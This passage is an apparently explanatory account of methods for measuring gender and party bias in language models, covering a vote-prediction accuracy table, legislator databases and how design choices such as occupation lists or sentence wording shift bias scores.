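| Model | Accuracy, all "male" | Accuracy, all "female" | Drop | Unexplained difference between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 | 67.6% | 63.3% | 4.3 | 0.6 |
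| Mistral Large | 77.8% | 70.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.4% | 78.3% | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.3% | 81.4% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 83.7% | 83.7% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The word "female" made the models less accurate on the same speeches, whoever had given them. The researchers describe this as lower accuracy in predicting women's votes. Because the speeches are identical, the ratio of men to women and the differences between them can't affect the comparison. But this design doesn't show that the models predict the votes of real women less accurately than those of real men.

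The last column is a check on the published figures. The researchers also ran the test with every speaker's true gender and again with the genders swapped. Across those two runs, as across the two runs in the table, each speech is labelled "male" once and "female" once, so both pairs would have the same average accuracy if only the label had changed. For Claude 3.5 Haiku the averages differ by 2.2 points, so something else must have varied, which makes its drop of 3.1 points less certain. The drops for Mistral Large and LLaMA 3.2 are much larger than the discrepancy. GPT-4o's drop amounts to a single speech out of 1,548.

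Larger rosters cover more countries. The Comparative Legislators Database (CLD), created by Göbel and Munzert, covers more than 67,000 past and present legislators from 16 countries, according to its website. Its records include Wikidata item numbers, so a researcher can use them to fetch labels in other languages. However, the CLD is a poor independent check on Wikidata. *Parliaments Day-by-Day* (2021), which introduced another database of legislators, pointed out that the CLD and EveryPolitician both draw on Wikidata. An error in a Wikidata item can therefore appear in all three.

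The Global Legislators Database by Carnes et al. has most of what a researcher needs for matching, but it leaves out upper chambers. If about 27% of its nearly 20,000 members are women, the standard error of a gap between men and women would be 0.016, which is three times that of the English list of politicians but still small enough for almost any purpose. Matching on fame would need another source, such as page views or the number of Wikipedia editions with an article about the person.

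Parliamentary records also allow tests that leave individual politicians out. For *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, researchers collected 2,701 Dutch motions, 10,584 Norwegian ones and 2,480 Spanish ones. They included every motion voted on in the chosen years, because the questionnaires that people usually use to test a model's politics have only 20 to 65 statements, which experts select. For each party, they then calculated

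bias = average of (model's vote with the party named − model's vote with no party named)

with 1 for a vote in favour and 0 for a vote against. Since the two votes concern the same motion, a difference between parties can't come from the motions that each one really proposed.

A test of party names doesn't measure the effect of gender, but the data could be used to test both. The Dutch records list the members who submitted each motion, so a researcher could look up their gender on the official roster and see whether a model's vote changes when the prompt names a woman from the party instead of a man.

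### How small choices change the result

Correcting the list leaves many other decisions, and some matter as much as the ratio of men to women. In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) made harmless-looking changes to two well-known tests of whether models associate occupations with a gender. In one test, a model reads a pair of sentences such as "The doctor bought a bagel" and "The man bought a bagel" and must recognise that neither implies the other. Negating the verbs reduced one model's measured bias from 41.64 to 13.40 and changed its rank relative to another model. In the other test, adding a short clause to the sentences reversed the order of two models.

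The experiment most similar to choosing politicians varied the list of occupations. The researchers drew a random tenth of the list 100 times and repeated the test with each draw. The scores of three models overlapped so much that their order depended on which occupations were drawn. Shortening a list of 250,000 politicians to about 1,300 carries a similar risk, even if the short list has equal numbers of men and women.

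Some results are less fragile. In the study of parliamentary votes, smaller models sometimes changed their vote when the researchers reworded the instructions, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini rarely did, and the overall left lean remained under every wording. The models each voted on thousands of motions, so a few changed votes made little difference to the average.

Selvam and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of uncertainty with every bias score. For a list of politicians, once a model has scored every name, the researcher can draw hundreds of new lists from the stored scores, each with equal numbers of men and women, and publish the range of results. This requires no further queries to the model, but it can't show how the model would have scored politicians who were never on the list.
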